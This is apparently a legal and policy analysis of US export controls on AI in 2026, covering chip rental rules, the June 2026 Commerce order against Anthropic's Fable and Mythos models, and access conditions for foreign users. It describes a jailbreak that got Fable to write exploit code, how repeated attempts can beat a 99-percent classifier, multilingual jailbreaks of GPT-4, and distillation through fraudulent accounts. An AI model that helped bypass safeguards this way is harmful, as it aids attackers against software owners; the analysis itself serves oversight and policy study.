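Much of the confusion before the November 2026 rule came from a BIS press release. On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would repeal it later, but it left the rule's worldwide license requirement in the Code of Federal Regulations. A later administration might not feel bound by that announcement, and the government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty.

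In 2023, BIS began requiring a license to sell advanced chips to companies with a parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The AI Diffusion Rule also moved this requirement from section 744.23 of the EAR to section 742.6, according to *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). When BIS abandoned the rule, some companies wondered whether the headquarters requirement still applied.

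On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the non-enforcement announcement was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. BIS would have had to submit it to both houses of Congress and to the head of the office before it could formally take effect. The office cannot make BIS enforce anything, so Rosenbaum and Levitt expected little practical effect. But the finding meant that exporters were relying on a waiver with no formal legal effect, and nobody had repealed the rule it waived.

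BIS answered the question about headquarters in its May 31 guidance. It reasoned that the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so its decision not to enforce that rule had never covered sales to these companies. The law firm Greenberg Traurig accepts this reading in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, describing the requirement as fully in force throughout.

That is probably the better reading of what BIS intended. But a distributor that sold chips to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary in early 2026 could argue that it lacked fair notice, because the regulations at the time set out the requirement only in a section that BIS had rewritten and later disowned. BIS also did not define the "bona fide operators" it allowed to keep using their chips.

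### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS filed its interim final rule for public inspection on November 16, 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. An interim final rule binds companies while the agency takes comments and may revise it. The comment period closes on January 19, 2027.

The core of the rule is a new section 744.24 of the EAR. Under it, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a license for advanced chips when a party has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center, "wherever located", that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. This includes access through a reseller. The control covers the computers in entry 4A090, the chips in entry 3A090 except separately sold high-bandwidth memory, and related software and technology.

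BIS will decide license applications case by case. It calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", but the rules are still looser for renting chips than for buying them. A Chinese company's overseas subsidiary needs a license to buy a single H100 but can rent hundreds without a license.

**The threshold.** A volume is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 in total processing performance:

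12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758

An operator can thus provide up to 758 H100s without a license under this section. With newer chips, it takes fewer to reach the limit. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds, excluding the "sparse" figures.

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Most chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 (2022) | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 (2024) | 36,000 | 333 |

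The limit is low compared with what frontier training needs. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But BIS wanted to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and a few hundred H100s can serve a capable model to many users. A fixed limit will also cover smaller and smaller clusters as chips improve. Lennart Heim pointed out this problem with the AI Diffusion Rule's thresholds.

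BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centers, meaning sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a unified whole. Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H100s in Johor and 500 in Batam, across the strait in Indonesia. Their combined TPP of 15,824,000 is over the limit, but each site is under it on its own, so the company exceeds the limit only if the sites are linked. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the machines that serve these customers from the rest, and suggests that companies comment on how BIS calculates the total.

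It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all customers combined. BIS's introduction refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes companies in the plural. An operator with ten unrelated Chinese customers, each renting 100 H100s, is within the limit on the first reading and well over it on the second.

The control still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data center bought them for local hospitals and later starts renting a large share to a Chinese company, whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, needs a license, even if they had no part in the original sale. BIS also removed the usual exemption for foreign-made products with only a small share of controlled American content, so putting the chips in a foreign-built server doesn't take them outside the EAR.

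An operator that was already providing this much computing power before the rule appeared must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS is threatening to restrict the operator's future shipments, over which its power is clearest, but does not say outright that continuing the service would be an offense. A separate 30-day allowance protects some shipments already on their way.

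The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommendation systems, which choose what online shoppers and social media users see. BIS thinks they pose less of a security threat.

Data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters must look into their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. These checks cover more than the license requirement does. For example, a Singapore company that is 20 percent owned by a Chinese fund would not trigger the license requirement if its ultimate parent is Singaporean, but the data center operator still has to find out about the fund.

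Chip factories and packaging firms must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data center chips, and BIS has narrowed the ways they can overcome that presumption. Those ways now depend partly on where the chip's designer or the designer's ultimate parent is based. This should make it harder for a company to order chips through shell companies, as Huawei did at TSMC, at least when the factory can identify the real parent.

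BIS removed the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, several of its license exceptions and entry 4E091, the classification for advanced model weights. It kept the exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips. BIS therefore no longer has its license requirement specifically for weights, but it can still restrict a particular developer by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. The rule also imposed licensing on five countries.

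Nscale, a British cloud company, gave a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance access to more than 2,000 B200 chips in a Norwegian data center, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). At 36,000 TPP each, 2,000 chips have a combined TPP of 72,000,000, six times the threshold. The test is where the ultimate parent is headquartered, so Norway's close ties with Washington and the subsidiary's address in Singapore make no difference.

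Under this section, Nscale needs a license by February 17 if ByteDance trains or runs language models on the chips, but not if ByteDance uses them only to recommend videos. Nscale has strong reasons to comply, since it has filed to sell shares in the United States and has large deals with Microsoft and Anthropic. But the ByteDance subsidiary supplied 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, and an operator with a customer that important and no American business might choose not to comply.

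### Is renting out computing power an export?

Under ECRA, an export is the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, or the release of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country. An item is a commodity, software or technology. A customer in Beijing who rents an H100 in Norway receives none of these from the operator, only the results of calculations. BIS took roughly this view in its opinions of 2009 and 2014, and the November 2026 rule does not fully reverse it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

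People who want chip rental treated as an export argue that a weapons laboratory gets the same simulation results from rented chips as from chips it owns, so a control on ownership alone fails to achieve its purpose. That is a good reason to want authority over rentals, but renting is hard to fit into the statutory definition of an export, which concerns the movement of items.

BIS avoided the problem in November by regulating the delivery of the chip according to the service it will support. BIS clearly has the power to do this before the chips ship. Its legal case is weaker for chips already in place, because it has to treat a new remote customer as a change of "end use or end user" and therefore as an in-country transfer. An operator could reply that it remains the end user and is still renting out computing power, as before. BIS could answer that renting to a hospital and renting to a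 Chinese AI developer are different uses. A court could accept either argument.

Morrison Foerster also calls BIS's assertion in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centers with Chinese remote users "significant but contestable." This matters for the 90-day deadline because an operator that applies for a license has to tell BIS about its existing service and may fear that BIS will use the application as evidence of a past violation.

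### Does Congress have to act?

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The bill would add remote access to the activities that ECRA lets the Commerce Department control, so BIS could regulate it without relying on a chip shipment or a change of use. The House passed an earlier version in 2024, but it died in the Senate.

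The gap remained on June 26, when Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, a narrower bill described in IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). They argued that existing controls restrict sales of advanced chips but do not adequately address renting them. Their bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, which would not by itself stop any rental. BIS still relied on the movement and use of chips when it wrote the November rule, as expected of an agency with no new power over remote access.

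The rule's opponents can argue from these bills that BIS lacks the power to control renting, since Congress would hardly need to grant a power BIS already had. But judges usually give unfinished legislation little weight when interpreting an older statute, because members vote for a bill for many reasons, including to remove doubt. The House vote is better evidence that Congress would soon override a court ruling against BIS.

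BIS does not now control rentals from data centers inside the United States, but Congress could give it that power. A chip that an American company installs in Virginia has never been exported, so section 744.24 appears to let a Chinese company rent it unless another control applies, such as the one on support for foreign military intelligence. It would be odd if the rule mainly moved Chinese customers from data centers in Norway to ones in Virginia, although American officials could monitor them more easily there.

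A broad power over remote access could also cover ordinary businesses that use American cloud services and researchers who log in to university clusters. The risk to them would depend largely on how narrowly BIS applied the power, and after 2025 exporters had little reason to consider its rules predictable.

### Emergency powers and customer identification

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed regulating the renting of computing power under a different statute. The rule would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those that trained large AI models capable of assisting cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same checks.

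The proposal rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President regulate foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. It relied on the emergency President Obama declared over cyberattacks in 2015. President Trump ordered the customer checks in January 2021, the day before he left office, and President Biden added the reporting on AI training in 2023. The department took comments until April 2024 and issued no final rule before Biden's term ended.

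Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025, but not his own 2021 order. The department can therefore revive the identity checks as long as the 2021 order and the cyber emergency remain in force. It would have a harder time justifying the reports on AI training.

The 2021 order also contains an unusually clear example of conditions scaled to a host country. The Commerce Secretary may restrict cloud accounts from a whole foreign jurisdiction after considering how much malicious activity comes from it, whether it has an evidence-sharing treaty with the United States, and how well it has cooperated with American investigators. These factors concern what a government does about a particular harm, and are much more specific than the "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" that BIS cited for Brazil.

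Emergency powers have the advantage of covering transactions and services even when no item leaves the country. But the 2024 proposal was aimed at American providers and their resellers, so it would not have covered Nscale, a British company that rents out its own machines. The statute also protects personal communications and the exchange of information, and the President has to renew an emergency every year. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the statute does not authorize tariffs. Identity checks are much closer to its text than tariffs are, but the ruling shows that judges will enforce the statute's limits.

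### How much courts can review

Courts have less power to review decisions under ECRA. Congress exempted most of what BIS does under the statute from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. BIS does not have to ask for public comments before a rule takes effect, and a company generally cannot sue because a decision was arbitrary or ignored the evidence. Brazil's cloud companies would therefore struggle to make BIS explain in court why their country was on the November list and India was not.

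A company can still claim that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its statutory powers. If the government prosecutes it, the company can also contest the meaning of a rule as a defense. Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, claimed that BIS had exceeded its statutory powers by putting it on the Entity List in 2020 over forced labor. It argued that ECRA did not allow listing for human rights abuses. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it in 2022. Because the usual form of review was unavailable, the company had to show that BIS had violated a clear and specific limit in the statute, and the judges found no such limit.

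In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The ruling's effect on export controls is uncertain because it rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, which mostly does not apply to them. It may therefore not help a data center operator who thinks BIS has read the word "transfer" too broadly.

Limited review makes rules quicker to issue and easier to change. It also leaves Congress as the main check on BIS, and foreign operators have little influence there.

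### Foreign objections

Other governments have long objected to American rules that still apply to goods after export. In 1982 President Reagan barred foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. The European Community protested that this broke international law, and a Dutch court ordered an American-owned company in the Netherlands to deliver its goods anyway. Reagan lifted the controls that November.

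The objection to these conditions is that a government may normally regulate only its own territory and nationals, not a foreign operator serving a foreign customer abroad. The United States answers that anyone who buys American technology accepts the terms that come with it. This argument works well for an operator that bought an H100 under a license with written conditions, but less well for one that bought its chips freely in 2024 and learned in November 2026 that it needed permission to keep a customer.

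China challenged the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. The United States maintains that such bodies cannot judge its national security decisions, and the organization's appeals body has not functioned since 2019. In October 2025 China adopted a similar technique, and the United States can hardly object to the principle. China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to ship certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the product's value. It suspended most of the measure a month later under a truce with the United States.

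The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has sometimes reduced the friction by exempting governments that run comparable controls. In December 2024, it created new foreign direct product rules to hold back China's production of advanced chips, but exempted equipment shipped from Japan and the Netherlands, among other countries. BIS could likewise waive section 744.24 for host countries whose governments themselves check who rents large amounts of computing power.

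### Could BIS base a condition on governance alone?

ECRA would probably allow BIS to refuse chips to a country, or impose stricter terms there, solely because the country lacked free elections, independent courts or an agency able to supervise AI. One of the purposes Congress listed in the statute is to carry out American foreign policy, "including the protection of human rights and the promotion of democracy". ECRA's provisions on countries that support terrorism also make licenses depend on how foreign governments behave. After the Changji Esquel ruling, a challenger would have to find a clear prohibition in the statute, which does not seem to contain one.

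BIS would still have a stronger legal case if it connected the country's governance to a specific risk involving the chips. Weak courts make it easier for a government to seize a data center. A police force with no legal limits may use one for surveillance. A malfunctioning AI system that nobody in the country can stop might damage infrastructure elsewhere, and protecting critical infrastructure from disruption is also among ECRA's purposes. A refusal based on elections alone would have to be justified as promoting democracy, and officials would struggle to explain why the same principle did not apply to the UAE.

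BIS has less power when a country's governance gets worse after the chips arrive. If a coup replaces a friendly government, the same company may go on using the same chips for the same customers. Because neither the end use nor the end user has changed, there is no in-country transfer and BIS has no new license application to refuse. It could stop further shipments, or add the operator to the Entity List if it had specific facts about that company. But it could legally restrict how the installed chips are used only if the original license included conditions covering a decline in governance.

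## Conditions on foreign users of AI models

Most foreign users of American AI never own or rent a chip. A law firm in Toronto or a student in Jakarta sends requests to a model, and the developer normally decides who may use it. For 18 days in June 2026, foreigners also needed the Commerce Department's permission to use two of Anthropic's models.

### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos had fewer, so Anthropic offered it only to a few organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity. Before the release, testers from the American and British governments, private groups and the company had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards,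 according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of them. They got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Accounts of what happened next differ. David Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

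The is-informed letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. In it, Commerce Secretary Lutnick required a license before the company provided either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (as quoted in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. "Foreign person" excludes US citizens and permanent residents but covers, for example, a French engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans.

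Lutnick's order set the same license requirement for every host country. A hospital in Britain, whose government had helped test Fable, needed the same license as a Russian intelligence agency. The department had often used is-informed letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

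### How the department lifted it

Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. Three days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The members asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

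On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organizations from the license requirement for Mythos, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The organizations were American and operate or defend critical infrastructure. Axios reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable remained unavailable, so Mythos came back first even though it has fewer safeguards. That order is understandable because officials can vet a short list of users, but they have to rely on safeguards when a model is sold to the public.

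Lutnick withdrew the rest of the order on June 30. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three promises Anthropic had made: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. Fable returned worldwide on July 1, but Mythos did not. Although Mythos no longer required a license, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which foreign partners could have it.

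Washington could limit access to a model without issuing an order. On June 26, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

### Whether the safeguards got better

Anthropic's main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks risky ones. The company says it stops the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes the blocked request to an older, weaker model. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, which hinders programmers who use Fable for routine debugging.

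A 99 percent success rate is weaker protection than it sounds against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of getting through, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

Anthropic says that what gets past the classifier may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The attacker would also leave a record of dozens of blocked requests, so the classifier works much better if someone reads the logs.

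The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why a worldwide ban was needed. Anthropic also found that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit Fable had written, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the capabilities in the Amazon report as nothing new. If that is right, the order denied foreigners something they could have got from a Chinese developer. The department has not published an assessment showing otherwise.

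The more lasting result may be a scale for rating jailbreaks, the techniques that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first two. With an agreed scale, the government could say in advance what score would lead it to act.

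In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. BIS consults other departments on licenses but does not need their agreement to send an is-informed letter. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risk, and that CAISI does such assessments. He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the president's executive order of June 2. Under that executive order, developers can volunteer to show their models to the government up to 30 days before release, though after June 12 it is hard to call this entirely voluntary.

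There is a case for what the department did. It believed it had found a dangerous flaw in a product already on sale, and it could act within hours, while a public rule would have taken months. It got a fix and several promises in less than three weeks. But the need for speed does not explain why the order covered Canada. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, called the episode "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" and noted that BIS was also letting advanced chips go to China for a share of the revenue.

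### Is a model's answer an export?

Three things might count as the export when a foreigner uses a model: the weights, the answers, or access to the model itself.

The weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees through the "deemed export" rule, which treats the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Rozenshtein points out that this could deny access to some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw. The June 26 letter removed that problem by exempting them.

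Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the fullest case that access is not an export, relying on BIS's own earlier positions. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a "release", because it does not reveal the technology. BIS also leaves object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, out of the deemed export rule, although a skilled engineer can work backward from it to the programmer's original instructions. A Fable user sees even less than someone who has the object code. Mayer Brown adds that companies have long relied on BIS's old opinions leaving remote access outside the rules, and that those opinions were still on BIS's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

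The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this to Claude. If enough answers can reproduce much of what a model does, using the model is closer to acquiring it. However, the same reasoning would cover object code, which BIS has chosen to exempt, and it hardly applies to a customer who asks ten questions a day.

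The narrower theory is stronger. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and Rozenshtein thinks some answers could qualify. The EAR have controlled technology for developing "intrusion software" since 2022, so a detailed answer on how to build such a tool might need a license whether a model or a human expert wrote it. Under this theory BIS would not have to show that access is a release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But the theory would justify controlling only a small share of answers. Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not name any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

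BIS already scales its rules for cyber tools by country. A license exception lets companies send most of these tools to most destinations, with tighter limits on government users in many Group D countries. The controls on intrusion technology do not cover people who share vulnerabilities to fix them. The June order had none of these distinctions.

### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on ECRA's section on emerging technologies (50 U.S.C. 4817) and the EAR's section on foreign military intelligence (744.22). Each supports part of what he did.

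Section 4817 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* expressly lets the Commerce Secretary impose interim controls by "informing a person that a license is required for export", which is a good basis for using a letter. But the power covers technology that an interagency process has identified as essential to national security, and the section requires that process to include public notice and comment. House members asked whether the department had followed this process. Kessler's answer about interagency review was about is-informed letters in general, so it does not settle whether Section 4817 requires more.

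The same section directs the Secretary to consider the lists of restricted countries, and the likely uses and users, when deciding how strict a control should be. Congress therefore seems to have expected strictness to vary with these factors. An order that treats every country and use alike is hard to reconcile with that instruction, though a company would struggle to enforce the instruction in court.

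Under section 744.22, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, along with the countries in Group E, which the United States treats most strictly. Canada and Britain are not among them. BIS could argue that only a worldwide control would work, because a Chinese agent can use a model from anywhere by using a false name or a Canadian front company. That argument is plausible for a tool as dangerous as Mythos, but it would also justify a worldwide license requirement for almost anything sold online.

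Applying the section literally would also have required Anthropic to apply to BIS on behalf of a Toronto law firm. Applicants must provide all they know about the military intelligence use, and Anthropic would have had none to describe. BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic could have expected a refusal.

### Speech and due process

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company sued on June 23, asking a federal court in Washington to vacate the order. It argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the export statute and that Fable and its answers are "informational materials". Congress has barred the President from using emergency economic powers to block such materials.

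Harvard Law Review treats that bar as a limit on emergency powers that does not apply to the EAR. This is true of the EAR in general, but section 4817 itself forbids the Secretary to use it on technology that the bar describes. By citing section 4817, Lutnick may have made the limit apply in this case. Legion would still not necessarily have won, because the bar has exceptions for some material that the government already controls on security grounds.

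A constitutional claim would be strongest if an American brought it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that foreign organizations abroad have no First Amendment rights. Anthropic and its American customers do have those rights, and they also lost access under the order. In 2000, a federal appeals court hearing a challenge to export controls on encryption found that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that national security can justify limits on what code does. A judge might well protect Fable's essay on contract law but allow a control on working attack code, which is another reason for a narrow order.

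Anthropic could argue that the government denied it due process by taking away a product's market without giving specific reasons or a chance to respond. The government can act first in an emergency, but it normally has to offer a hearing afterwards. Legion's position was weaker. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), but the order bound Anthropic, and Legion lost access only indirectly. The department withdrew the order a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted, so the suit is unlikely to settle much.

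Anthropic had another possible defense, the EAR's exemption for published software and technology. Harvard Law Review considers it plausible because so many people could use Fable. But combining it with the main defense would be risky, because the claim that Anthropic had published the model would be hard to reconcile with the claim that using the model reveals nothing about it.

### What BIS can still do

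Private weights are probably still technology under the EAR. But since they lost their own classification in November 2026, they need a license mainly for embargoed countries, blacklisted recipients and forbidden uses. An American developer can now install its best model in most countries without asking BIS for permission. This is a strange result five months after BIS stopped the same kind of company from letting Canadians query its model.

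Mayer Brown suggests that BIS would do better to publish a temporary entry in the part of the control list reserved for new technologies than to send another letter. The entry would set out the technical features that concern BIS and apply to every developer whose model had them. It could also vary by country, as most entries do. But it would not settle whether access to a model is an export, so a developer might still argue that the entry covered only the weights.

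### Conditions companies set themselves

Now that the June order is no longer in force, most conditions on foreign users are terms in a contract with the developer. These terms are older than the government's conditions and in some ways stricter.

**Country lists.** OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of supported countries, and neither includes China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking programmers' connections from unsupported places. These lists depend heavily on where a user appears to be, and a determined user can disguise that. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in order to copy its abilities:

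16,000,000 / 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges per account

A busy programmer could easily reach that number, so an individual account might not have looked suspicious. Anthropic had to find the pattern across accounts.

**Ownership tests.** In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever they operate. It argued that such firms can be forced to share data or help intelligence services. Amodei later said that cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue. The test is broader than the one BIS uses for rented chips, which depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. If three unrelated Chinese firms each owned 20 percent of a Singapore company, it would have no Chinese parent but would probably fail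 Anthropic's test, because it would be 60 percent Chinese-owned. BIS has a similar 50 percent rule for companies owned by blacklisted organizations, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postpones the rule until January 10, 2027.

**Identity checks.** In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a check that asks organizations for a government identity document from a supported country before they can use some advanced models through its programming interface. In February 2026 it added a program that gives verified users more freedom to do cybersecurity work. Such checks establish who someone is but not always their nationality, since a driver's license, for example, does not show whether its holder is a citizen. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers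 and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans, but it would have to collect passports from millions of people who use its models for routine tasks.

**Banned uses.** Anthropic's usage policy restricts surveillance and weapons work, but the company can agree to exceptions with particular governments. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military use in January 2024. Later that year, Meta made an exception to its general ban on military use of its Llama models for the national security agencies of the United States and close allies, in effect scaling its terms by political alignment.

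These bans can put a developer in conflict with its own government. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk in early 2026. The two were still fighting over that label in court when the June order came. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. These facts do not prove that the order was retaliation, but the department cannot easily show otherwise without published criteria.

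Companies can change their rules quickly, and users have little recourse to appeal them. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that these rules give private firms control over access to strategically important technology, although the firms' commercial interests may not match the public's. A developer that earns money from every request has a reason to avoid scrutinizing its most lucrative customers.

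### What a scaled standard for users could contain

Conditions on users should probably depend first on the capability they want, and only then on the host country. Someone in Vietnam who wants a letter translated poses no more risk than someone in Norway who wants the same, and checking either of them would achieve nothing. The host country starts to matter when the user wants a capability that could do serious harm, or when the user is the host government.

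**Verified identity.** Ordinary users would need only an account. An organization that wanted a model like Mythos would have to prove who owns it, name the employees who will use the model, and show that it controls the systems it wants to test. The last requirement matters most for cybersecurity, because the same request can help an organization repair its own system or break into someone else's.

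**Logging.** Anthropic required every Fable customer to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. That is long enough to catch a clumsy attacker, but probably not one who spreads the work over months. Keeping logs longer is also risky, since they may contain a law firm's client files or a utility's network plans. One compromise would be to keep full records for a short time and only the safety alerts for a year or more.

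**Incident reports.** A foreign organization with a high-risk model would promptly tell the developer about stolen passwords, misuse by staff or an AI system that had acted outside its instructions. The developer would tell the US and host governments. Anthropic has promised to report malicious activity to the US government. European law already requires operators of essential services to send their national authorities an early warning of significant cyber incidents within 24 hours, so a standard could reuse those reports.

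**Limits by capability.** The clearest example is Fable and Mythos, two versions of one model. Which version a user can buy depends on how much the developer knows about them. A scale of access could have more levels between these two. A hospital might get help finding flaws in its own software but no working attack code, while a national cyber agency could get both.

**Local testing.** Developers test mainly in English and on general tasks, but safeguards can fail in other languages and on more specialized work. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University translated harmful requests into less common languages such as Zulu. By trying each request in several languages, they got around GPT-4's safeguards 79 percent of the time. Newer models may do much better, but a ministry in South Africa would want to check that before relying on one. To test misuse safeguards, local testers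 would try to bypass them in the languages people there use. To test alignment, they would give the system realistic work on a copy of the organization's network, then check whether it stayed within its permissions, reported honestly what it had done and stopped when told to.

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Amodei has called for mandatory testing of developers' models by outside experts for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Local tests would add to this rather than replace it, since a hospital can check whether a model follows its instructions but should not test whether the model can design a virus.

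As of December 2026, parts of all five exist, but no single standard combines them, and no US regulation requires foreign users to meet them to get access.

| Condition | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Companies' own checks for some advanced models and cyber tools | A legal duty to check foreign users of models |
| Logging | Anthropic's 30-day retention for Fable | A common period or format |
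| Incident reports | Anthropic's promise to Washington, EU duties on developers and essential services | A duty on foreign users to report misuse or malfunctions to the developer |
| Limits by capability | Separate versions and lists of approved partners | Published criteria for who gets which version |
| Local testing | Government testing in a few countries, including Britain | Any effect of the results on access |

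The EU comes closest to placing duties on users. Its AI Act will make organizations that use AI for high-risk purposes, such as hiring or running infrastructure, keep the system's logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. The EU has moved to postpone these duties until December 2027. They will depend on what the organization uses AI for, so they will be the same whether a firm uses an American or a Chinese model.

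Suppose power companies in Poland and Vietnam both want to use Mythos to find flaws in their control systems. Each would verify its owners and staff, limit the model to its own systems and accept logging. The Polish company already has to report cyber incidents under EU law, and Polish courts can review a police demand for its data. Vietnam's security ministry has much wider powers over companies, so Anthropic might run the scans itself and hand over only the list of flaws and repairs. The Vietnamese company could still fix its grid, but its government could not take over an account and use the model against another grid.

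## How host countries respond and whether they turn to other suppliers

A Vietnamese power company that lets Anthropic scan its control systems can fix the flaws Anthropic finds, but it loses the service if the US government orders Anthropic to stop. Governments that depend on American AI in this way, including close allies, have reasons both to accept American conditions and to look for another supplier. So far, most have accepted the conditions on chips but hedged against relying on American models.

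### What host governments object to

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), of the University of Surrey, argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that depending on AI that a foreign government can cut off within days is itself a security risk. They start from a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign against about thirty organizations, in which Anthropic's coding agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. If attackers work this way, defenders will need comparable models to find and repair flaws in time. An order like the one of June 2026 can take those models away from an ally's defenders, while attackers can still get models by opening accounts under false names or downloading open weights.

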